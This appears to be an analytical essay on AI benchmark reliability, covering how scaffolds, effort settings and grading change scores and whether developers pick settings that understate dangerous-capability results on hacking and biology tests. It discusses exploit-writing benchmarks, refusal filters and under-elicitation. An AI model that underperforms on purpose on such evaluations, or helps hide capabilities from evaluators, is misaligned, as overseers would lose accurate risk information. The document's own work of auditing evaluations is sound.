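ARC-AGI-3 is only one test, and its standard scaffold suited OpenAI's models badly. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for a more general answer in *Just a Wrapper?*, which analyzes results from HAL. Their data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on tests of coding, web browsing, research and similar work. HAL typically runs each model in both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark, and records cost as well as score.

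The team used regression to compare the influence of scaffolds and models. Regression estimates how much each of several factors can account for differences in an outcome. They first converted each score p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. On this scale, going from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so a scaffold could look good just because its benchmark is easy. Gundlach and colleagues therefore began with a regression that contained only the benchmark and the cost of the run, which explained about 52% of the variation in scores (an adjusted R² of 0.519). They then added either the model or the scaffold, and the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation.

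This result describes how much performance a user gets for a given price, and it does not mean that scaffolds generally affect scores more than models do. The regression holds cost fixed, and better models often cost more, so some of their advantage is counted under cost. The result also depends on which scaffolds and models HAL included. Scaffolds would look more important if the scaffolds in the set differed more or the models differed less.

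Gundlach and colleagues say that the scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks may also fit them so closely that they would do worse elsewhere. They describe their work as a first pass, and they had Claude Opus carry out and review the analysis under their guidance.

On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, some scaffolds reached the same accuracy as others for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold per year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of progress. This is the extreme case, but it means two developers with the same spending limit could in effect give their agents very different budgets.

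The effect of changing scaffolds varied by benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data work, the specialised scaffold made models consistently more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, which tests general assistant skills such as web research, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between model scores on the two GAIA scaffolds was only 0.17. This means a pair of models had about a 58% chance of keeping its order, calculated as (1 + τ) / 2, compared with 50% if the two rankings were unrelated.

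The ranking of models on SciCode, a scientific programming test, stayed largely the same. On CORE-Bench Hard, results with the specialised scaffold and with Claude Code were negatively correlated, so models that did well with one tended to do badly with the other. HAL used Claude Code with Claude models, so this comparison probably covers a few closely related models whose order could easily change by chance.

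### Setting shifts beside model gaps

The table lists cases where the same test provides both a setting shift and a model gap. All figures are in percentage points. A positive gap means the model named first scored higher.

| Test | Change of settings | Models | Setting shifts | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 2024 | Standard scaffold to pseudoterminal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | +2.5, −7.5 | 0 | +10 |
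| Irregular's ten attack scenarios | Average success to solved at least once | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | +31, +33 | +32 | +30 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Older test software to updated version | Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5 | −4, +3 | +3 | −4 |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | Goose to OpenCode | Qwen 3.6 Plus, MiniMax M2.5 | +2, +8 | +10 | +4 |
| HAL, coding | General-purpose scaffold to SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 | +34, +34 | +22 | +22 |
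| ARC-AGI-3 | Standard scaffold to OpenAI's context management | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | +36, +25 (Sol on public games) | +55 | Not known |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The same | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 | +25 (public games), not known | +7 | Not known |

How much a setting shifts scores is a poor guide to whether it will change the order of two models tested under the same settings. The HAL and Irregular shifts are over 30 points but leave the gap between models almost unchanged. On the Virology Capabilities Test, shifts of 3 and 4 points reverse the order, though Anthropic doesn't consider those differences meaningful. The order changes when the two models' shifts differ by more than the gap between their scores, in favour of the model that was behind.

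### Close rivals and successive generations

Leading models from different companies often score within a few points of each other, and ordinary test settings can change a score by more than that. OpenAI reported 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench and 74.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That gap is 0.7 points. Reminders to keep trying had a much larger effect on the same test, raising Claude Mythos 5.1's average by 5% of the maximum score.

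CyberGym has the same problem. Sol leads Grok 4.6 by 3.9 points, which is unlikely to be chance on such a large test, but the two published scores for GPT-5.5 differ by 8.1 points. Several other settings also shift scores enough to reorder models with close scores, including hardware (6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0), repeated submissions (10 points on the same test) and scaffolds (up to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified).

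Scores for successive generations of one company's models are often much further apart. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a blog about AI, lists OpenAI's scores for Astra and Sol on two hacking tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, while Sol scored 78.5% and 30.3%. The ExploitGym gap is 12.1 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points if OpenAI ran all 898 tasks once for each model. A difference in settings would have to account for more than 7 points of that gap before chance could plausibly explain the rest. One company is also more likely than two rivals to use similar settings for both models.

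Even so, the scores for an older model need checking. OpenAI's ExploitBench figure for Sol was 73.5% before Astra's release and 78.5% afterwards. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave Sol 5.5% and later 11.5%, and that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers can't use. Both figures are too far below 78.5% to be the same measurement under the same settings. Astra's lead over Sol could therefore range from 21.5 to 94.5 points, depending on which figures are compared.

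Some generations also have similar scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. Sol improved on that by about 7 points, less than a third of the 25 points it gained on the public games from a change of settings. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, and Opus 5 improved on it by 30 points. Whether a new generation's lead exceeds the effect of settings therefore depends on the test, the company and the number of months between the models.

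### When rankings change

For their audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues built a common testing program that standardised the prompts, answer limits, marking and other choices without changing the questions. They then compared each model's rank under this program with its rank under the original procedures. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one of the eight benchmarks.

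This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because each model could move on any of eight benchmarks. If a model had a one-in-four chance of moving three places on each benchmark, and the benchmarks were independent, it would have a 90% chance of doing so at least once. Some of the movement also came from correcting faults, such as the rule that stopped Qwen3.6 before it answered.

Berriche and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across the benchmarks' 23 tasks, so models that were much stronger on one task tended to be stronger on most others. But models could still rank differently on tasks that seemed to measure the same skill. For two pairs of similar tasks, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was only 0.29 and 0.24, largely because the benchmarks differed in whether they gave partial credit and accepted alternative names for the same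 answer.

The number of places a model moves in the ranking also depends on how close the models' scores are. If the scores are spaced 1 point apart, a shift of just over 3 points moves a model past three others, but if they are spaced 10 points apart, the same move takes a shift of more than 30 points.

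## Whether a developer's settings favour its own case

Developers choose the settings for many of the scores they publish, and they have an interest in the results. A high score on a product benchmark, which a company reports to show customers how good its model is, helps sales. A low score on a dangerous-capability test can save the company money, because a high one may lead to safeguards that make the model harder to sell. For example, Anthropic accepts that its filters on Claude Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests, and it restricted the earlier Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills.

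A developer that wants a high score on a product benchmark and a low score on a hacking test could work toward both without faking a result. It could run the product benchmark at the highest reasoning effort with a carefully tuned scaffold, and run the hacking test on default settings. Both scores would be accurate for their settings, but only the first would show the model near its best.

### Reasons to look dangerous

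The two incentives aren't always opposed, because a high score on a hacking test can also be good publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic's caution over that model may be justified but has "elements of a publicity stunt". In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi accepts Anthropic's claims about the model's hacking skills, citing the bugs it found and the cooperation of large technology and security companies. Thezvi argues that false claims would quickly have backfired, but true claims can also be good publicity, so the two views could both be right.

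A developer can also use the same test for either purpose. In its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic put CyberGym in the chapter on general capabilities, alongside coding and mathematics, and Cybench in the chapter on safety thresholds. Five months later, it put both in the hacking chapter of the Mythos Preview card.

A developer gains less from a low score once it has accepted a high risk rating for its model. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to help with known biological weapons and applies the matching safeguards, so it would gain little from a low virology score. The incentive to score low is strongest when a model is close to a threshold that its developer hasn't yet accepted it has reached.

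### Comparing two tests in one card

Readers can look for signs of bias by comparing a product benchmark with a dangerous-capability test in the same system card. Because the company and the model are the same, a difference in settings is easier to interpret than a difference between rival companies. The two tests should be similar, ideally both agentic. If their settings differ, readers can work out which score the difference is likely to raise.

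According to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used max effort as its standard for coding and other product tests, but ran its hacking tests at default effort and without extended thinking. In the hacking tests, the model could still use a "think" tool to reason between steps.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Adaptive | Off, with a "think" tool |
| Effort | Max | Default |
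| Trials per task | 5 | 1 |
| Token budget per task | 1 million | Not stated |
| Second run with more time | Yes | None reported |
| Score | 82%, or 92.1% in the second run | 83% |

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench a second time because it thought the time limits might be preventing the model from showing its full ability. It raised the limits to four hours, roughly four times the original, and used corrected versions of some tasks. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 under these conditions, and that model's score rose from 68.3% to 75.3%.

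Anthropic had little to gain from a low Cybench score, although these settings, taken alone, are what one would expect from a developer that wanted high product scores and low danger scores. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task it attempted, and Anthropic called it the most capable hacking model the company had released. Anthropic also corrected grading errors that had marked successful Cybench solutions as wrong. A developer hoping for low scores would have had little reason to look for those errors.

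### Effort levels in the Grok 4.6 card

xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 mostly shows its own model at "high" effort beside rivals at "max" or "xhigh". Effort labels aren't comparable between companies, but xAI could have shown Grok 4.6 at xhigh too. The card has xhigh scores for five tests, and for four of those it gives a score at high effort too.

| Test | High | Xhigh | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
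| CursorBench (coding) | 69.9% | 70.8% | 0.9 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 65.9% | 67.0% | 1.1 |
| EEBench (circuit design) | 53.0% | 60.0% | 7.0 |
| CADBench (mechanical design) | 87.8% | 88.4% | 0.6 |

Using high effort therefore works against xAI on product benchmarks, but usually by only about a point. It may also help the company, because xAI advertises Grok 4.6 as needing fewer steps and output tokens than other leading models, and a good score at a lower effort level supports that claim.

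The card has 21 product benchmarks, which cover coding, office work, engineering, AI development and search, and nine tests of hacking or biology skills. All five tests with xhigh scores are product benchmarks. Chance could easily produce this suspicious-looking pattern. If xAI had picked five of the 30 tests at random, all five would have been product benchmarks about one time in seven.

The difference in effort also has a simpler explanation, since it seems to depend on who ran the test rather than on whether the test measured danger. Outside organisations ran all five tests with xhigh scores. When xAI ran a test itself, it used high effort, even for product tests such as web research, where a higher score would have helped it.

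The choice of settings could still matter for the danger scores. On CyberGym, Grok 4.6 came third, 3.9 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol. A one-point gain would leave it third, but a gain as large as the one on EEBench would put it first. In biology, xAI concludes that Grok 4.6 scores below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, but the chapter doesn't print those thresholds beside the scores, so a reader can't tell whether a few more points would have changed the conclusion.

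### Comparisons with rivals

A developer can also favour itself through the settings it uses for rival models. xAI describes InferenceEval, its internal test of changes to its own software, as a task to complete in Grok Build. If xAI also ran the other models in Grok Build, they had to work in a scaffold built for Grok. On several tests run by outside organisations, including EEBench, each rival model used its own developer's scaffold.

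Other choices in the card help xAI's rivals. On DeepSWE, xAI used the best result it could find for each rival. In its main results table for Mythos Preview, Anthropic similarly gave GPT-5.4 the 75.1% that OpenAI had reported on Terminal-Bench with a specialised scaffold. GPT-5.4 had scored only 68.3% when Anthropic ran it under the test's normal limits.

Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined the tables that four companies published with new models in early September 2026. Marie has no objection to copying a rival's score if the source is clear and the test conditions match. She sees a problem when a developer tests its new model with the latest scaffold and the highest effort, but compares it with rivals' scores that are older or were obtained at lower effort.

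Some of Marie's examples show why one suspicious score isn't enough to establish bias. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Meta reports 68.3% for Claude Opus 5, while Anthropic and Google report 75.4%. The lower figure favours Meta, which was promoting its own model. But on AutomationBench, Meta reports 50.3% for the same rival, almost twice the 26.9% that Anthropic reports. Meta had little reason to inflate a rival's score, so the two companies probably used different versions of the test or different settings.

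### Innocent explanations

Cost could explain why Anthropic ran each CyberGym task only once, but it is a less convincing reason for the lower effort. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview five times at max effort on every problem in three sets of SWE-bench coding tasks, or about 7,700 runs. CyberGym and Cybench together took about 1,900 runs. The hacking runs may have been longer, but Cybench took only 350, so Anthropic should have been able to afford max effort there.

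A developer has little reason to try harder on a test where its model already scores at the ceiling. This explanation fits Cybench better than CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83%, although Anthropic later dropped CyberGym as saturated, and some of the unsolved tasks may be faulty or close to impossible. Infrastructure limits explain why Anthropic left out five Cybench tasks, but not the effort level it used.

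Developers may also keep old settings so that new scores remain comparable with earlier ones. If so, the same settings should appear in earlier cards. But in November 2025, Anthropic said it had tested the best snapshots of Opus 4.5 both with and without extended thinking. This description was general and may not cover every hacking test, but it makes it less likely that Anthropic turned thinking off five months later to keep scores comparable.

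Old test software is a more likely reason in biology, since Anthropic's virology test only recently began supporting newer models' effort settings. But the update raised one model's score and lowered another's, so the old software doesn't seem to have consistently understated models' virology skill.

### Evidence that would separate bias from habit

If a developer's settings were biased, they should shift scores in its favour across several releases. Anthropic's cards don't show that pattern. Using the best snapshot's scores for Opus 4.5 tended to make that model look more dangerous, while running Mythos Preview's hacking tests at lower effort tended to make that model look less dangerous.

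The September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 gives mixed evidence. Anthropic again used max effort as the standard for product tests, and the section on hacking results doesn't state an effort level. For ExploitBench, Anthropic used the scaffold supplied by the test's authors instead of its own. But it also tried to get more out of the model on hacking tests by running ExploitBench both with and without reminders to keep going, and ExploitGym with time limits of two and six hours.

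Trying several settings is good evidence that a developer wanted to find its model's best performance. Anthropic has clearly done this on product benchmarks. A correction to the Mythos 5 card changes the effort level at which Fable 5 "performed best" on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from max to high. On FrontierCode, a coding test, Anthropic reports Fable 5.1's score at medium effort, where it peaked. At higher effort, the model made more small edits outside the task, which the test counts as failures. Max effort therefore doesn't always give the highest score, so a reader should look for the level that does.

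Disclosure counts in a developer's favour because it lets readers spot the difference in settings. Anthropic disclosed the lower settings for Mythos Preview's hacking tests. But a fully documented test can still be weak. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for organising test reports, warns of "safetywashing", where developers present complete paperwork as proof of a careful evaluation.

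Strong settings don't remove a developer's discretion either. Opus 4.5's benchmark scores roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that the model had crossed the company's next threshold for AI research. Anthropic still concluded that it hadn't, partly because none of the 18 employees it surveyed thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. That conclusion may well have been correct, but it relied on the judgement of people who worked for the developer.

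### What outside reviewers say

Reviewers mainly complain that developers don't show they tested their models hard enough. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't state its elicitation conditions is only a claim about "a testing configuration". It cites Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, as observing that models often fail without tools or a scaffold and then succeed when testers provide better ones.

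*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the written safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company gives reasons to think its elicitation matches the effort a real attacker would make. The median company scored 18% overall and 21% on risk treatment, which covers safeguards and continuous monitoring. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%.

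Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies' policies promise, not what the companies do, so the low scores don't show that the companies tested their models badly. They acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective, and they set a high standard, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They criticise vague promises because outsiders can't check whether a company has kept them. They also found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry.

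Developers partly answer this kind of criticism in their cards, though none replies directly to Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic calls the outside hacking results for Mythos Preview a lower bound and expects the model would do better with more tokens. It also notes that outside testers of the model's AI research skills had too little time to run many experiments. For Opus 4.5, it calls using the best score from any snapshot conservative. xAI points to the outside evaluators who confirmed its hacking results.

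According to the first two statements, the tests may have missed some ability, but neither includes an estimate of how much. Using the best snapshot helps, but it doesn't show what a stronger scaffold or a larger budget would add. A developer could address this more directly by publishing hacking and biology scores at two or more effort levels, as xAI did for four of its product benchmarks.

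## Rerunning the test: common settings or each model's best

If two developers' settings differ too much for their scores to be comparable, someone has to rerun both models. The tester can use the same settings for both or run each model in the scaffold that suits it best, and this choice can change the result.

Common settings remove differences in tools, prompts and budgets, but no scaffold suits every model equally well. A tester who wrote the scaffold while working with one company's models may have adapted it to those models without noticing. McFadyen and colleagues, who ran every model in one simple scaffold, warn that comparable settings don't guarantee that each model performs as well as it can.

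Running each model in its own developer's scaffold is closer to what an attacker would do, since attackers can use the same products as other customers. But the score then depends partly on how well engineers built the scaffold, so one model may beat another only because its scaffold is better. Scaffolds also change often, so a tester who repeats the run a few months later may be using different software.

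### One scaffold for every model: ExploitBench

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley designed *ExploitBench* to compare models in a common scaffold. For each of 41 flaws in V8, the agent gets the patch that fixed the flaw, the same six tools and up to 300 turns. Each model has three trials per flaw and gets credit for anything it achieves in any of them. V8's sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attacker can reach through a flaw, stays on.

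The scaffold has two variants. In the baseline variant, the agent works without interruption. In the nudged variant, the scaffold prompts the agent to submit something if it goes 50 turns without submitting, to consolidate its progress once it has used three-quarters of its turns, and to continue if it stops early. The test also includes runs of GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's current coding agent (not the 2021 model of the same name).

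For three of the nine models, the table shows the number of flaws on which the model reached each of two rungs of the ladder. The lower rung is a building block for an attack inside the sandbox. The top rung is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses.

| Model | Set-up | Building block inside the sandbox | Arbitrary code execution | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
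| Claude Mythos Preview | Baseline | 35 | 18 | $204 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Nudged | 37 | 16 | $299 |
| GPT-5.5 | Baseline | 13 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Nudged | 22 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 20 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Baseline | 16 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nudged | 8 | 0 | $20 |

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic post, reports that Mythos Preview reached arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws across both variants combined. It therefore succeeded on 13 flaws in both variants, on five only in the baseline and on three only with nudges. The only other model to reach arbitrary code execution did so on two flaws, in a proprietary scaffold. The Decoder identifies that model as GPT-5.5, which had succeeded on only one flaw in the preprint a week earlier.

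The common scaffold seems to have understated GPT-5.5's ability. In Codex, GPT-5.5 built its first tools inside the sandbox on 20 flaws instead of 13, at about a fifth of the cost. Unlike the benchmark's baseline scaffold, Codex manages a long history for the model. Still, switching to Codex added only one success at the top rung, where Mythos Preview led by 18. There are no matching results for Mythos Preview in Claude Code, and a scaffold made for Claude might have widened the gap.

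Nudges helped GPT-5.5 on the lower rung and seemed to hurt Gemini. But Gemini's connection failed about three times as often in the nudged runs, and these failures ended trials early. Part of its drop may therefore come from the failures rather than from how it responds to nudges.

Accounts differ on who ran the Claude models. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran them and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. In their preprint, Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits but was not involved in the measurements. Checking transcripts can reveal cheating or a wrong setting, but not runs that a developer left out. That concern is smaller here because the Claude models had five trials per flaw and the headline results use the three with the lowest identification numbers, which is harder to abuse than choosing three freely.

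### Each model in its own scaffold: ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* pairs each model with the scaffold its developer recommends and allows two hours and one trial for each of its 898 tasks. The agent gets an input that triggers a flaw but doesn't see the patch. To succeed, it must capture a flag by exploiting the intended flaw. An AI judge reads the transcript to check that the agent didn't use an easier one.

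The last column below, which is not in the paper, is the average number of calls to the model divided by the average length of a run.

| Model | Scaffold | Flags captured | Successes with the intended flaw | Model calls per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Code | 226 | 157 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 210 | 120 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 65 | 54 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 36 | 15 | 4.3 |
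| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 18 | 12 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 9 | 7 | 3.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 11 | 4 | 2.1 |

Mythos Preview had 157 intended successes, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Both ran in the same version of Claude Code at max effort, so the scaffold can't explain the gap. The time limit probably understated the gap. When the team allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after the second hour.

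Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less secure. It is 37 tasks ahead if a success must use the intended flaw, but 16 ahead if any captured flag counts. On the Linux kernel tasks, GPT-5.5 leads with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12.

The marking also differed slightly. Two AI judges marked most models' runs, and humans settled disagreements, but a Claude judge alone marked the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. In a check against human experts, that judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that used another flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, far too few to remove its lead.

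The prompts were nearly identical. Cheng and colleagues describe them as identical, but *ExploitGym* discloses that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, which could have affected the model's score.

### Turns or hours

Lee and Brumley chose a turn limit because a time limit penalises models on slow servers. They point out that the number of turns varied about eightfold between models in ExploitGym's two-hour runs. Slow servers don't explain most of that spread, because the number of calls per minute varied by a factor of only 2.6. Opus 4.7 made the fewest calls because it often decided that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped, after 14 minutes on average.

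Even so, a time limit could favour GPT-5.5. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.5 would make about 650 calls in two hours and Mythos Preview about 340.

A turn isn't the same amount of work for every model either. ExploitBench's prompt encourages models to run several commands at once, so a model that does this can get more done in 300 turns. The models also differed about threefold in how many tokens they wrote per turn. A tester has to choose one limit, but can report turns, tokens, time and cost for every run.

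### Why Mythos Preview's lead differs between the tests

Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 18 to 0 on ExploitBench, where both models used a common scaffold, and 157 to 120 on ExploitGym, where each used its own. The narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.5 nearly catches up once it has a suitable scaffold, because the scores come from different benchmarks.

Security defences are a better explanation. ExploitGym's main runs turned them off, whereas ExploitBench keeps V8's sandbox on. When ExploitGym reran the successful tasks with standard defences on, Mythos Preview's successes on V8 fell from 38 to 17, and GPT-5.5's from 27 to 3. With defences on, Mythos Preview has a large lead in both tests, even when each model uses its own scaffold.

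### OpenAI's later ExploitBench scores

In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports ExploitBench scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores give credit for partial progress, so they aren't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 51%, which counts only the flaws (21 of 41) on which the model ran code of its choice.

Mythos Preview has scores for partial progress too. The Decoder reports averages of 9.55 of the 16 markers without nudges and 9.90 with them, or 60% and 62%. OpenAI listed Mythos Preview at 74.2% when it published its earlier score for Sol. The most likely reason for the difference is that the lower figures average the trials, while OpenAI combines the progress from all of them.

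| | Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The benchmark's own | Not given beside the scores |
| Turn limit | 300 | Not given beside the scores |
| Variant | Baseline and nudged, three trials each | Not given beside the scores |
| Trials per flaw | 3 or 6 | 5 for Astra |
| Reasoning effort | Not given beside the scores | Whichever level scored highest |
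| Measure | Flaws with arbitrary code execution, or average markers | Markers combined across trials |

The two scores used different measures and numbers of trials, and it's unclear from the passage in the launch post whether the scaffold, turn limit and variant were the same. Sol's 78.5% is only 4.3 points above Mythos Preview's 74.2%, so we can't tell from these scores which model is better at writing exploits.

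Astra's score is easier to interpret because it is perfect. To get 100%, Astra must have reached the top rung on each flaw in at least one of its five trials. Mythos Preview did so on about half the flaws, even with six trials. More turns, a better scaffold or Astra's possible memory of old flaws could explain some of that gap.

To reduce the effect of memory, OpenAI built another test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The 5.5% that The Next Web found in the launch post comes from this test, so it shouldn't be compared with Astra's 100% on the original test. Astra's fall from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure the effect of memory, because the newer flaws may be harder and OpenAI describes the results as rates of arbitrary code execution, which leave out partial progress.

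### A small rerun, step by step

A tester with access to two models could run one modest experiment to find out which does better under common settings and which does better when each runs in its own scaffold.

1. Choose the tasks before running anything. ExploitBench's 41 flaws are a reasonable start because a program marks the results, but the tester should add some flaws that became public after both models finished training. The tasks also need to be hard enough. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes only small differences between Astra and Sol on its short challenges, where both already did well, but a wide gap on its long scenarios.

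2. Run both models in the benchmark's scaffold, then run each in its developer's scaffold. This gives four sets of results. To explain a gap between two published scores, the tester should instead run both models under each developer's published settings.

3. Reproduce a known score first. If GPT-5.5 does much worse in the baseline scaffold than it did in the original study, something is probably wrong with the installation or the connection.

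4. Give every run the same large limit and the same hardware, and record the turns, tokens, minutes and dollars used when the agent reaches each marker. A limit of 300 turns would match the original study, but a few longer runs would show whether either model was still making progress.

5. Give each flaw at least three trials per set-up and sort the failures by cause. The log should separate refusals, blocks by a filter, lost connections, early exits and runs that reached the limit. The tester should repeat only the runs that lost their connection. Epoch AI usually clears all such errors before it publishes a score.

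6. Publish a curve of score against budget for each of the four combinations, along with the result of every trial. Readers can then calculate an average or a best-of-three score themselves, and see whether the models change places as the budget grows.

### What the rerun would cost

With three trials for each of the 41 flaws, each combination of model and scaffold takes 123 runs. The estimates in the table below use the ExploitBench costs for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in place of costs for newer models. Nobody has published a cost for Mythos Preview in Claude Code on this test, so the table uses its cost in the benchmark's scaffold.

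| Model | Scaffold | Cost per run | Cost of 123 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Benchmark's own | $204 | $25,100 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Code | $204 (assumed) | $25,100 |
| GPT-5.5 | Benchmark's own | $51 | $6,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | $10 | $1,200 |
| Total | | | $57,700 |

Testing the whole procedure first on five flaws, with one run per combination, would cost about $2,300 and could catch a broken connection or a high refusal rate before the tester spends the rest of the budget. With Opus 4.7 in place of Mythos Preview, at about $30 per run, the full experiment would cost about $15,000. These figures exclude staff time and computers, which need about 80 gigabytes of storage for each flaw's software.

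How the tester connects to the models also affects the cost. Lee and Brumley found that connecting directly to the developers, instead of through an intermediary service, halved the cost and left the scores unchanged. Direct connections let them reuse about 99% of the text the models had already processed, while the intermediary let them reuse none.

This experiment could confirm a gap as large as 41 flaws to 21, but 41 tasks are too few to confirm a gap of 4 points. Running all 898 ExploitGym tasks once in each of the four combinations would be more precise, but would cost about $124,000 at GPT-5.5's average of $34.55 per task.

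Older tests are much cheaper to rerun. HAL's *Cybench* page lists costs of $0.48 to $266 for running all 40 tasks with models from 2024 and early 2025. But the leading models now solve nearly all of Cybench, so rerunning it couldn't show which is better.

### What outsiders can't reproduce

Outsiders can download ExploitBench's code and tasks, but not the model versions that developers use for many of their own tests. The main obstacle is getting helpful-only models, which have no refusal training and which only the developer can supply. ExploitGym used special access programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic that turned off the filters but didn't remove the refusal training, and GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks.

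A rerun without special access may measure only the safeguards. When the ExploitGym team turned OpenAI's usual filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first command in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, the agent made only a few calls and made no progress.

Astra would be at least as hard to test. The released model refuses to write working exploits, even to demonstrate a flaw, though OpenAI plans to loosen this for some defenders. Monitoring can also stop a task in the API. OpenAI says in its system card that it trained Astra to refuse more requests from users flagged as high risk. A tester who submits hundreds of exploit-writing tasks could well be flagged, and Astra could then start refusing more of them partway through the experiment.

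Outsiders may also be unable to get the exact model, scaffold or tasks. OpenAI ran its tests in its research environment or through its API, and warns that the results may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Its test on recent flaws is also internal. Lee and Brumley have published the transcripts of the eight publicly available models in their study, but not those of Mythos Preview, so outsiders can't recheck the study's most important result in the same way.

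A developer could remove many of these obstacles without releasing a dangerous model, by giving an independent tester temporary access to a helpful-only version and letting the tester choose the tasks, run the trials and publish the results. Comparing two companies' models would require both companies to give the same tester that access.
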